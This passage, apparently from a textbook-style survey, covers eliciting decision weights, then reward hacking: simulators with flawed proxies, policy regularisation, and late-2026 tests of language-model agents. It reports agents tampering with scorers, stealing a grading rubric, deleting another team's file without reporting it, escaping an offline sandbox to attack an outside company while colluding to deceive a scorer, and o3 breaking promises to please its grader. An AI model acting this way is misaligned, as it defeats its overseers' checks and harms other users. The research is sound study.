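Group averages can hide how individuals change their weights when an attribute is split. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, found that a split could either raise or lower the weight an individual gave the attribute. Pöyhönen attributes this to people choosing numbers that express little more than a ranking, which the analyst then scales to sum to 1.

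Some methods use only the ranking, and these can go wrong even when the person is perfectly consistent. One such method, SMARTER, averages all sets of weights that fit the ranking. The van owner ranks delay above fuel, so SMARTER gives delay 0.75 and fuel 0.25. If the analyst splits delay into two equal halves, each half has a true weight of 0.3, so fuel, at 0.4, now ranks first. SMARTER then gives fuel 0.61 and the two halves of delay a total of 0.39.

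Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) analysed 61 environmental and energy decisions in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* to see whether such effects occur outside the laboratory. They found that the structure of the list can substantially influence the weights, particularly when people first weight broad objectives and then divide each objective's weight among its parts. Each part tends to get more weight when the objective has few parts. However, nobody knows the true weights in these cases, and people may have chosen the structure to fit what they cared about.

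*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) offers a way to correct for these biases. Its model assumes that people start from equal weights within each group and then adjust towards their real preferences, so an analyst can estimate the influence of the equal starting weights and remove it. Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence of a general tendency towards equal weights in their 61 cases, which is a reason to test the assumption before relying on the correction.

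### The form of the question

Different questioning methods start people at different numbers, and the starting number affects the weights. In Pöyhönen's example, a person who starts by giving 10 points to the least important of four attributes might rate them 10, 20, 40 and 70. If the same person starts by giving 100 points to the most important, the ratings might be 70, 80, 90 and 100. The ranking is the same, but the top attribute has a weight of 0.50 in the first case and 0.29 in the second.

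Asking people for words instead of numbers doesn't make their weights more reliable. The analytic hierarchy process, a popular method that compares attributes in pairs, converts "strongly more important" into a ratio of 5. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also tried a scale on which the phrase meant 2.33, and people used it about equally often (22% of answers on the usual scale and 18% on the other). The usual scale also stops at 9, so with ten attributes no weight can exceed 0.50, however much more the person cares about one of them.

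When outcomes are uncertain, analysts also need to know how people feel about risk, and they usually ask about lotteries. They may ask what sure amount would be as good as an even chance of $200 or nothing. Suppose the person says $80. On a scale where $200 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, $80 has a utility of 0.5. Analysts can instead offer $80 for certain and ask what chance of winning $200 would be equally good (the indifference point). A consistent person would say 50%. An answer of 60% would give the same $80 a utility of 0.6.

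Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked the same people both forms of the question and found that the answers disagreed systematically. With gains, people tended to seem more cautious when they had to name a probability than when they had to name a sure amount. A likely reason is that, when people are asked for a probability, the sure amount starts to feel like money they already have, so losing the gamble feels like a loss. An analyst who uses only one form will not notice the disagreement.

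A starting value suggested by the analyst can also distort the scale for a single attribute. To find the scale's shape, the analyst may ask which value is halfway in desirability between the worst and the best, and suggest one to start from. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, tested this procedure with 320 people and found that the starting value could change both the scale and the options' overall scores. Suggesting no starting value, or adding a second, opposing one, reduced the effect.

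### When a weighted sum is the wrong form

Better questions can't help if no set of weights describes what the person wants. Under uncertainty, a weighted sum can describe a person's preferences only if they meet a condition called **additive independence**, which means that preferences between gambles depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's values, not on which values occur together.

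An analyst can test the condition with two gambles. In the first, half the days are fast and cheap, and half are slow and expensive. In the second, half are fast but expensive, and half are slow but cheap. Speed and cost are each at their best half the time in both gambles, so any weighted sum scores both gambles at 0.5. An owner who might lose a contract after a slow, expensive day will prefer the second gamble, and no choice of weights can express that preference.

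*On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design* (Abbas and Cadenbach, 2018) reviewed engineering applications and found that designers relied almost exclusively on the weighted sum and a related multiplicative formula. The multiplicative formula needs a weaker condition than the weighted sum does. This condition, utility independence, means that preferences between gambles on one attribute do not change with the levels of the others. Utility theory itself requires neither formula. Pöyhönen notes that the independence a weighted sum needs when outcomes are certain often fails, and that analysts usually don't check it.

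Physical relationships between attributes are a common reason utility functions fail. Abbas and Cadenbach give the example of electrical power, which equals current² × resistance. A current of 1 with a resistance of 4 gives the same power as a current of 2 with a resistance of 1. If only power matters, the two settings should have the same utility. But if a designer assesses current and resistance separately and multiplies the two utilities, the settings will generally get different scores.

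The second example is a company that machines parts with an expensive tool. If the company is risk-averse, its indifference point for one gamble is 94.5%. Utility independence would require this figure to stay the same when the tool's life changes. With a tool life of 1.5 hours, the company would then have to be indifferent between options it values at $615 and $515.

Abbas and Cadenbach recommend first calculating what each design is worth, using the physical relationships, and then applying a single utility curve for risk to that value. They also identify three errors in the choice of attributes:

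- **Counting something that matters only through another attribute.** A firm that wants market share only for the sake of profit should use it to predict profit, without giving it a weight of its own. The test is whether the firm would accept less profit in exchange for more market share.
- **Giving different weights to different costs.** A dollar spent on assembly costs the company as much as a dollar spent on materials, so the two belong in one total.
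- **Treating a probability as an attribute.** The chance of a breakdown belongs in the calculation of expected utility, and the harm from the breakdown belongs in the utility function.

This works well when a firm cares only about profit, but Abbas and Cadenbach then count environmental harm only through its effect on costs and sales. The noise from the night vans would be left out of the calculation unless it cost the parcel company money. A public agency that cares about both noise and money for their own sakes still has to decide how much money a given reduction in noise is worth.

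### Asking better questions

**Swing weighting** puts the range into the question. For the buyer whose offers differ by up to $20,000 and 10 days, it works as follows:

1. The buyer imagines an offer that is worst on everything, with the highest cost and the longest delay.
2. The buyer chooses the one attribute they would most like to move from worst to best. Here it is cost, and the analyst gives this swing 100 points.
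3. The buyer rates the other swing against it. If a day is worth $100, ten days are worth $1,000, or a twentieth of the cost swing, so delay gets 5 points.
4. The analyst divides each number by the total of 105, which gives weights of 0.95 and 0.05.

Fischer's index of 0.62 shows that people still adjust too little with this method. Monat proposes a different remedy. Each person names a value they would call excellent and one they would call terrible, regardless of which options are available. These two values fix the scale, and the person then states ordinary importance weights.

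Monat compared the methods with 42 students and staff, who considered three cars with prices within $200 of one another. The cheapest car cost $100 less than the next cheapest, but had slightly worse fuel economy and style. Six people's scores put the cheapest car above the next cheapest with swing weights, but nobody's did with Monat's method. Two thirds of the participants preferred giving importance weights. Where the two methods disagreed, the median swing weight on price was 0.33, compared with 0.11 where they agreed, which suggests that some people had not allowed for the small price range.

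However, Monat designed the test to expose this weakness, and a buyer might reasonably prefer saving $100 to gaining one mile per gallon and one point of style. The fixed scales also varied widely. The price people considered terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, so the same importance weight could put very different values on a dollar.

In **consistency checks**, the analyst asks for the same information in another way. Once the weights are set, the analyst can work out what they imply and ask whether the person agrees. The buyer who kept weights of 0.5 would be asked, "These weights mean you would pay $2,000 to save one day. Would you?" The analyst can also use both forms of the lottery question, or split an attribute and ask again. Pöyhönen recommends that an analyst guide people through such checks, and found in small, preliminary experiments that learning about the method could reduce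 the biases.

In a **sensitivity analysis**, the analyst varies one weight, keeps the others in proportion, and notes when another option becomes the best. For the vans, that happens when the weight on delay rises from 0.6 to about 0.71. The choice stays the same if the owner's answers vary by only 0.05, but it could change if a different questioning method moved the weight by 0.2, as in Pöyhönen's example.

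The test misses errors larger than the changes the analyst tries. If the buyer's analyst varies the cost weight between 0.4 and 0.6 after the range has stretched, the value of a day runs from $1,333 to $3,000, far from $100. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* points out that rankings depend on the scoring scales even when the weights stay the same, so the analyst should vary the scales too. Varying the weights also can't reveal the effect of an attribute that nobody listed.

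### Keeping a set of possible weights

With **minimax-regret elicitation**, an analyst can keep every set of weights that fits the answers so far instead of settling on one. For each set, a plan's regret is how far it falls short of the best plan under those weights. The analyst finds each plan's largest regret across the sets and recommends the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose we know from the van owner only that the weight on delay is between 0.5 and 0.9. The company also has a ring-road plan, with 18 minutes of delay and 30 litres of fuel per van.

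| Plan | U, delay weight 0.5 | U, delay weight 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Back roads | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Ring road | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The ring road is the cautious choice for now. The analyst then asks whether the owner would accept 9 more minutes of delay to save 7 litres per van. Someone with a delay weight of 0.7 would be indifferent, so if the owner says yes, the weight is below 0.7. The largest regret for the back roads is then 0.01, and the analyst can recommend them and stop asking without knowing the exact weight.

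Abbas and Cadenbach object that minimising the largest regret violates the basic rules of utility theory. For example, adding an option that is not chosen can change which of the other options the rule picks. If the company has only the motorway and the back roads, the rule picks the back roads. Adding an express plan with 6 minutes of delay and 40 litres of fuel makes the largest regret 0.15 for the motorway and 0.20 for each of the other two, so the rule switches to the motorway. The objection matters less as further answers shrink the regrets, but it still matters if the questioning stops early.

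Engineers who build learning systems often set weights by trial and error, adjusting them after seeing what the system does. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes replacing trial and error with questions asked in three steps.

First, the designer lists the objectives and asks why each one matters, until only fundamental objectives remain. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". The designer then finds measurable outcomes for these objectives, such as trip time in seconds.

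Second, an algorithm removes redundant measures. It uses a map of which measures cause which others, and can drop a measure if the ones it keeps account for all of that measure's causes. It finds the cheapest set that covers everything the designer wants to count. Dropping measures can cause a problem because the final reward is a weighted sum. For example, current and resistance fully determine power, but no weighted sum of the two ranks every setting by its power, so the designer would have to transform them first.

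Third, the program finds the weights by asking people to compare pairs of invented outcomes. Each possible set of weights is a point in a region, and each comparison splits the region in two. The program keeps the side that fits the person's answer. It chooses comparisons that split the remaining region near its centre, so each answer rules out a large share of the possibilities. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, and each tenfold gain in precision adds a similar number of questions. The program ends with a small region of weights that fit all the answers.

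Shi and Knox's paper is theoretical and includes no experiment with people. The method treats every answer as correct, so one mistaken answer permanently rules out the true weights. The program never asks about something it has already settled, so the designer's answers can't contradict one another and reveal the mistake. Repeating a few questions would take longer but would let the designer detect errors. Comparing whole outcomes might help with range neglect, since each question states actual amounts, but the splitting effect could return if the chosen measures describe one objective in more detail than another.

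### When equal weights are good enough

Setting weights carefully may be unnecessary for some tasks. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared equal weights with weights fitted by regression. For students' grade averages, predictions with equal weights had a correlation of 0.60 with the real results, while predictions with fitted weights had a correlation of 0.57 on new cases. Equal weights did worse at telling neurosis from psychosis using a personality test, with a correlation of 0.34 against 0.46 for fitted weights.

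Equal weights do well when people know which direction is good for each attribute, the attributes tend to rise and fall together, and there are too few data to fit the weights reliably. The effect of the second condition is easy to calculate. Suppose two attributes have the same spread and a correlation of r, and their true weights w1 and w2 sum to 1. The correlation between the equally weighted score and the correct score is

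√[(1 + r) / (2 × (w1² + w2² + 2r·w1·w2))]

Suppose two standardized attributes have true weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the attributes are uncorrelated, scores that weight them equally have a correlation of 0.89 with the true scores. This rises to 0.96 when the correlation between the attributes, r, is 0.5, and falls to 0.55 when r is −0.8.

Attributes often conflict in this way when a system chooses among good options. Once the company has discarded every plan that is slower and uses more fuel than some other plan, the faster of the remaining plans use more fuel. Weights therefore matter more in choosing between these plans than in predicting students' grades.

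Equal weights still send the vans down the back roads, so they work better than the programmer's 0.9 and 0.1. But this result depends on the scales. Dawes scaled each predictor by how much it varied in the data. The buyer also used equal weights, but with a cost range of $20,000, this made a day count for twenty times what it was worth.

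## Experiments that train systems on a flawed reward

Careful weighting can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but doesn't directly reward progress around it. The researchers expected a high score to mean a good race. Instead, the program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat crashed into others and caught fire, but it scored more than it could have by finishing the course.

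To learn which errors in a reward do harm, and when, researchers need to use several tasks rather than a single game, with proxies that are wrong in known ways.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

The parked car described earlier comes from an experiment in which Pan and colleagues trained programs in four simulators:

- **Traffic.** The program controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. It sees only its own cars and the ones directly in front of and behind them.
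- **Epidemic.** Each day, the program tightens, loosens or keeps the COVID restrictions in a simulated city that resembles Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections.
- **Atari.** The program flies a plane over a river and can shoot at enemies. It sees only the picture on the screen.
- **Insulin.** Every five minutes, the program decides how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, using readings from a noisy glucose monitor.

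Pan and colleagues trained each program on a proxy reward and then scored its behaviour with the true reward. Each proxy had one of three flaws: a misweighting, an ontological error or an error of scope. A proxy with an ontological error measures something other than what matters, or leaves out an attribute. A proxy with an error of scope measures too small a part of the world, as when a city monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes jams into local streets.

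| Simulator | Flaw | What is wrong with the proxy | Did true reward fall as models grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Acceleration counts too little | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Lane changes count too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Ontological | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
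| Epidemic | Misweighting | Health counts too little | No |
| Epidemic | Ontological | Political cost is missing | Yes, suddenly |
| Atari | Misweighting | Smooth movement counts too little | No |
| Atari | Ontological | Surviving without shooting replaces the game score | No |
| Insulin | Ontological | Health risk replaces the cost of treatment | Yes, gradually |

Only one of the four misweightings lowered the true reward as models grew, compared with four of the five other flaws. Nine hand-made cases can't establish a general rate, but the pattern is consistent with the theory, in which moderate errors in the weights do little harm and missing attributes can do a great deal.

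Pan and colleagues varied the size of the models by making the networks wider and deeper, which multiplied the number of adjustable parameters by 100 to 10,000. In the four cases where the change was sudden, the proxy reward rose rapidly at a certain size and the true reward dropped. The programs' behavior typically changed at that point too. For example, the car stopped merging and parked. An engineer who had tested only the smaller models would have had no warning of these changes.

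In the epidemic, the larger model tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, before intensive care units began to fill. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger model did better on everything the proxy measured. But people would have had to accept strict rules while seeing few signs of an epidemic, and the proxy did not include the unrest this might cause.

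Whether the larger model did worse in the insulin case depends on whose interests define the true reward. It lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger model's treatment still cost more overall. That makes it worse for a patient who struggles to pay for insulin, but a patient with good insurance might prefer it. Later researchers who reused this simulator treated health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

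A program can also become more capable without a larger network. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic program set its acceleration more precisely, its proxy score stayed about the same and its true reward fell. More testing of the population gave the epidemic program better information, but its true reward fell slightly and its proxy score did not clearly change.

Pan and colleagues found hacking even where the proxy and the true reward had a clearly positive correlation, so a designer cannot rule out hacking by checking that the two rise and fall together. They measured the correlation over 30 runs of each program, both early in training and at its highest proxy score. Only the proxy that replaced journey time with average speed had a negative correlation. Training lowered the correlations, but most stayed high.

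Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad programs without using the true reward. They measured how differently a program would act from a smaller one that people had found acceptable, given the same situations. The table shows how often two such detectors rated a randomly chosen bad program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task and flaw | Average difference in actions | Spread of the differences |
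|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, misweighting | 81% | 76% |
| Highway merge, scope | 75% | 57% |
| Highway merge, ontological | 53% | 71% |
| Highway bottleneck, misweighting | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic, ontological | 45% | 88% |

Neither detector worked everywhere, and each task included only 10 to 23 programs. An engineer who doesn't know which flaw a reward contains wouldn't know which detector to trust.

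### Keeping close to a reference policy

Designers can use regularisation during training instead of raising an alarm afterwards. They penalise the system for departing from a reference policy, which is a way of behaving that already works tolerably well.

*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking relative to the reference policy. A proxy is reasonable if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Hacking occurs if a system trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This definition is more lenient than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of behaviours in the opposite order from the true reward.

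By this definition, average speed could seem a good proxy for short journeys because faster traffic means shorter journeys when simulated cars drive as people do. Parking on a ramp forever barely affects the correlation because people hardly ever do it, but a program that optimises average speed still finds that behaviour.

The penalty depends on D, the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the reference. To calculate it, divide how often the new policy reaches each combination of situation and action by how often the reference does, average this ratio over the new policy's own behaviour, and subtract 1. D is zero when both behave in the same way. *Correlated Proxies* proves that

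True gain / s(true) ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / s(proxy) − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and s is the standard deviation of each reward under that policy. Designers can't maximise the left side, because they don't know the true reward. They can maximise the right side, which amounts to training on

Proxy − s(proxy) × √(1 − r²) × √D

The penalty disappears when the correlation is perfect and grows as the correlation weakens. If training makes the right side of the inequality positive, the new policy must be better than the reference.

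Suppose the parcel company's records contain three kinds of day.

| Plan | Share of past days | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Quick | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Fake scans | 1% | 2 | −1 |

The correlation between the proxy and the true utility is 0.58, because fake scans are rare. Past practice averages a true utility of 0.08. A program that simply maximises the proxy fakes the scans every day, which lowers true utility to −1.

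Faking the scans every day would raise the proxy by 1.89 but incur a penalty of 2.78, so the program would do better to change nothing. Its best choice is to use the quick plan on about 80% of days and fake scans on the other 20%, which raises the proxy by 1.09 for a penalty of 0.89. True utility rises by 0.52 to 0.6, and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.31. The company is better off on average, but its staff now fake the scans twenty times as often as before. The theorem allows this because its guarantee covers only total utility, not any particular kind of misconduct.

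#### Penalising actions or visited states

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in actions. They compare what the new and reference policies would do in the same situation, and add up the differences. *Correlated Proxies* instead penalises changes in how often the system reaches each situation and takes each action there.

Small changes in actions can accumulate into large differences in outcomes. In the insulin simulator, a program that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at every step stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Similarly, if a dispatcher left a few more parcels for the next day than people normally do, each day's decision would look almost normal while the backlog kept growing. *Correlated Proxies* proves that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a minimum improvement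 in true reward.

Penalising visits is harder in practice because no formula gives their frequencies. The researchers trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and used its output to estimate the ratio of the two policies' visit frequencies.

They tested the penalties on traffic, the epidemic and insulin, and added two tasks. In one, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. In the other, a chatbot's proxy is a small trained model of people's preferences, and the true reward is a larger such model. Trained reward models like these also fail under heavy optimisation. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, and higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

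| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as above |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

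Every program trained without a penalty did much worse than the reference policy. Penalising actions prevented most of this damage but did not improve on the reference policy in the epidemic and insulin tasks. Penalising visits improved on the reference policy in all four tasks where the two methods differ. The two penalties are identical for a chatbot because its answer counts as a single choice.

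With insulin, the penalty on visits closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a program trained on the true reward, but in the epidemic it closed only 11%. Regularisation stops the program from exploiting the missing political cost, but gives it no information about that cost.

The form of the penalty also affects the results. A version that counted visits to situations but not the actions taken there did better in the epidemic (−10.68), but barely beat the reference policy in traffic (−2.18). Language-model developers commonly use the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of chi-squared. Its penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so an answer that becomes a thousand times more likely counts as about 7, compared with about 1,000 under chi-squared. In the chatbot test, chi-squared scored slightly higher (16.94) than Kullback-Leibler (16.81).

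These figures are also favourable because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose that way. The theorem gives a penalty strength, but using it requires knowing r. The parcel company could estimate r by asking customers to rate a sample of past days, but a sample of 50 days has about a 60% chance of including no fake scans. In that case, the proxy and the ratings would agree perfectly, the estimate of r would be 1, and the penalty would be zero.

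### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The method considers every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy, with a fixed average and standard deviation. It evaluates each policy the system might adopt using whichever of these rewards rates that policy lowest.

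The calculation has four steps:

1. Rescale the proxy so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Let G be the new policy's average on this scale.
2. On the same scale, any reward in the set equals r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × remainder, where the remainder has no correlation with the proxy under the reference policy.
3. The proxy's part contributes r × G. The opponent can't change this, so it chooses the remainder, and makes it low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference does.
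4. The damage depends on how far the policy has moved in ways that the proxy doesn't explain. The total movement is D, and the rise in the proxy accounts for G² of it, which leaves D − G².

The worst possible gain is therefore

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

This is measured in standard deviations of the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* uses a similar formula that also penalizes the system for the movement that raised the proxy. Under that older formula, the parcel company's mix of 80% quick days and 20% fake scans had a guaranteed gain of 0.31. Under the new one, the guaranteed gain is 0.52, which equals the true gain. The two match here because only two possible rewards for the three plans fit the correlation, and the true one happens to be the worse of them. Training on the new formula would cut fake scans from 20% to 18% of days and raise the true utility to 0.64.

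The guarantee requires the true reward to belong to the set, so it fails if the designer sets r too high. It also requires the system to stay within situations that the reference policy sometimes reaches, because elsewhere nothing limits how bad the true reward could be. Liu and colleagues found that programs trained with the method in *Correlated Proxies* still visited some situations that the reference never reached, because the discriminator had received too little training to recognise them. Training it more thoroughly reduced these visits considerably and improved the worst-case results even with the older formula. However, in the theoretical bound, the part of the error that comes from limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as many.

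An opponent that can choose any reward may choose one that no person would have. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried an opponent that could choose only non-negative weights for a sum of known attributes. An engineer can see from these weights which attribute the system is most likely to neglect.

The researchers compared both versions with the older method on the same five tasks, but did not test the weighted version on insulin or the chatbot, where the reward had only one attribute. The new methods did better under the worst-case rewards, partly because they are designed to maximise the worst case, and remained competitive under the true reward. In a broader check on traffic and the epidemic, the researchers drew 1,000 possible sets of weights at each of several levels of correlation. The general version had a higher average and varied less than the older method over a wide range of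 these levels.

When the test added attributes that had been absent from training, such as political cost, the general version lost very little and the weighted version did worse. Assuming that the list of attributes is complete helps when the weights are wrong, but leaves the system less prepared for a missing attribute.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no principled way of choosing r exists yet. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case score, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. Unlike the tuning in *Correlated Proxies*, this doesn't require the true reward.

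### Language-model agents in late 2026

Language-model agents read instructions, write code and operate other software. Nobody can calculate the true reward for such open-ended work, so testers build scenarios in which they know what would count as cheating. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

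Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
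| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models in the test scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences between scores mean little because the test has so few scenarios. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but also sells private tests to AI developers.

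Some of the most capable models here cheat least, unlike in the simulators, where larger models often did more damage. The newer models from Anthropic and Google also cheat less than their predecessors in the table. But these models differ in much more than capability. Their developers also train them to behave well, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of capability.

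Rates of reward hacking also depend heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) collects results from several testers. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one coding test, and used elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a different coding test. That model classified 63% of the successful solutions as coming from looking up a known answer.

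Testers can also miss cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a monitor to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook cases. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. The agent kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service.

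In a worse case in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

#### Does a model pursue the task or the score?

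Counting how often a model cheats doesn't show what it would do if the score rewarded something else. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automatic program, scores the model's work. This score is a proxy for the true utility, which is what the developers intend. A model that pursues the score and one that pursues what the developers intend behave identically as long as the two goals agree.

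Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader:

1. They wrote a collection of false documents which described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and company leaders who value honesty. A second collection reversed these preferences.
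2. They trained one copy of the model on each collection.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

Simply stating the grader's preference in the instructions would have been easier, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during capability training, before any safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

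| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both collections lowered the early version's rate of broken promises, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

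Tests of coding style gave a similar result. The researchers created disagreements about harmless habits, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 tests. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or the company. Its choices changed little when the disagreement didn't involve the grader. The trend toward the grader was stronger in some tests than in others.

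Training a model to exploit faulty tests had a larger effect. Other researchers had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b this way, and its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results cast doubt on a common remedy for a flawed reward, which is to add training cases where the proxy and the true utility disagree, and reward the right choice. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which predicts its grader well will pass those cases too, so training on them won't push it to pursue something else. The early versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a released model receives, so their rates don't describe products in use. Measured rates can also depend on whether a model recognizes a test. In one hand-picked example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and users as a test, and submitted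 the code that the users preferred.

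## Experiments on side effects the function leaves out

Designers of real systems, unlike researchers who plant a flaw in a reward, often discover what they left out only after people start using the system. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, collects examples. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it kept cleaning. Another in South Korea mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and locked onto it. A self-driving car that minimises travel time is not rewarded for slowing down at a puddle, even if the splash soaks people on the pavement.

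They give three reasons why designers miss such effects: many are hard to foresee, products end up in places unlike those where their makers tested them, and people differ in what bothers them. Listing more attributes helps, but no list can be complete, because there are endless ways to do damage while carrying out even a briefly described task. A strong optimiser tends to drive unlisted attributes to their minimum, so researchers have looked for remedies that don't need a list.

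### Penalising changes to the world

An impact penalty charges a system for changing the world, whatever the change is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

Task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, d measures how far the current state has moved from it, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Weighting the penalty leaves room for changes that the task requires. A robot making an omelette still breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but a robot crossing a room avoids breaking a vase because the reward gained from a short cut is smaller than the penalty.

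The simplest test is a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares in which an agent moves one square at a time. A box stands between the agent and its goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back later. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, so without a penalty for side effects it takes the shortest route.

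Measuring change by whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, an obvious choice, fails here because neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position. After pushing the box right and then back, the agent is standing on the other side of it. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty of 1, and the short one still scores higher. The penalty is also the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since either makes the baseline unreachable.

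Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many possibilities the agent has closed off. Let R(x, s) be the agent's chance of ever reaching state s if it starts from state x. **Relative reachability** is

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

Suppose the room has 100 possible arrangements of agent and box, all within reach at the start. Pushing the box right puts 10 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.1β, and pushing it into the corner puts 60 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.6β. If the safe route takes two extra steps and the agent incurs each penalty once, any β above 4 makes the safe route better. But if β is above 500, the penalty for even the safe push exceeds the reward for reaching the goal.

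A discounted version of R shrinks with every step needed to reach a state, so it also penalizes changes that the agent could reverse with some effort.

### What to compare with

Only the agent moves things in the box world, so the choice of baseline hardly matters there. Relative reachability passed the test with all three baselines that Krakovna and colleagues tried. They added a conveyor belt to distinguish between the baselines.

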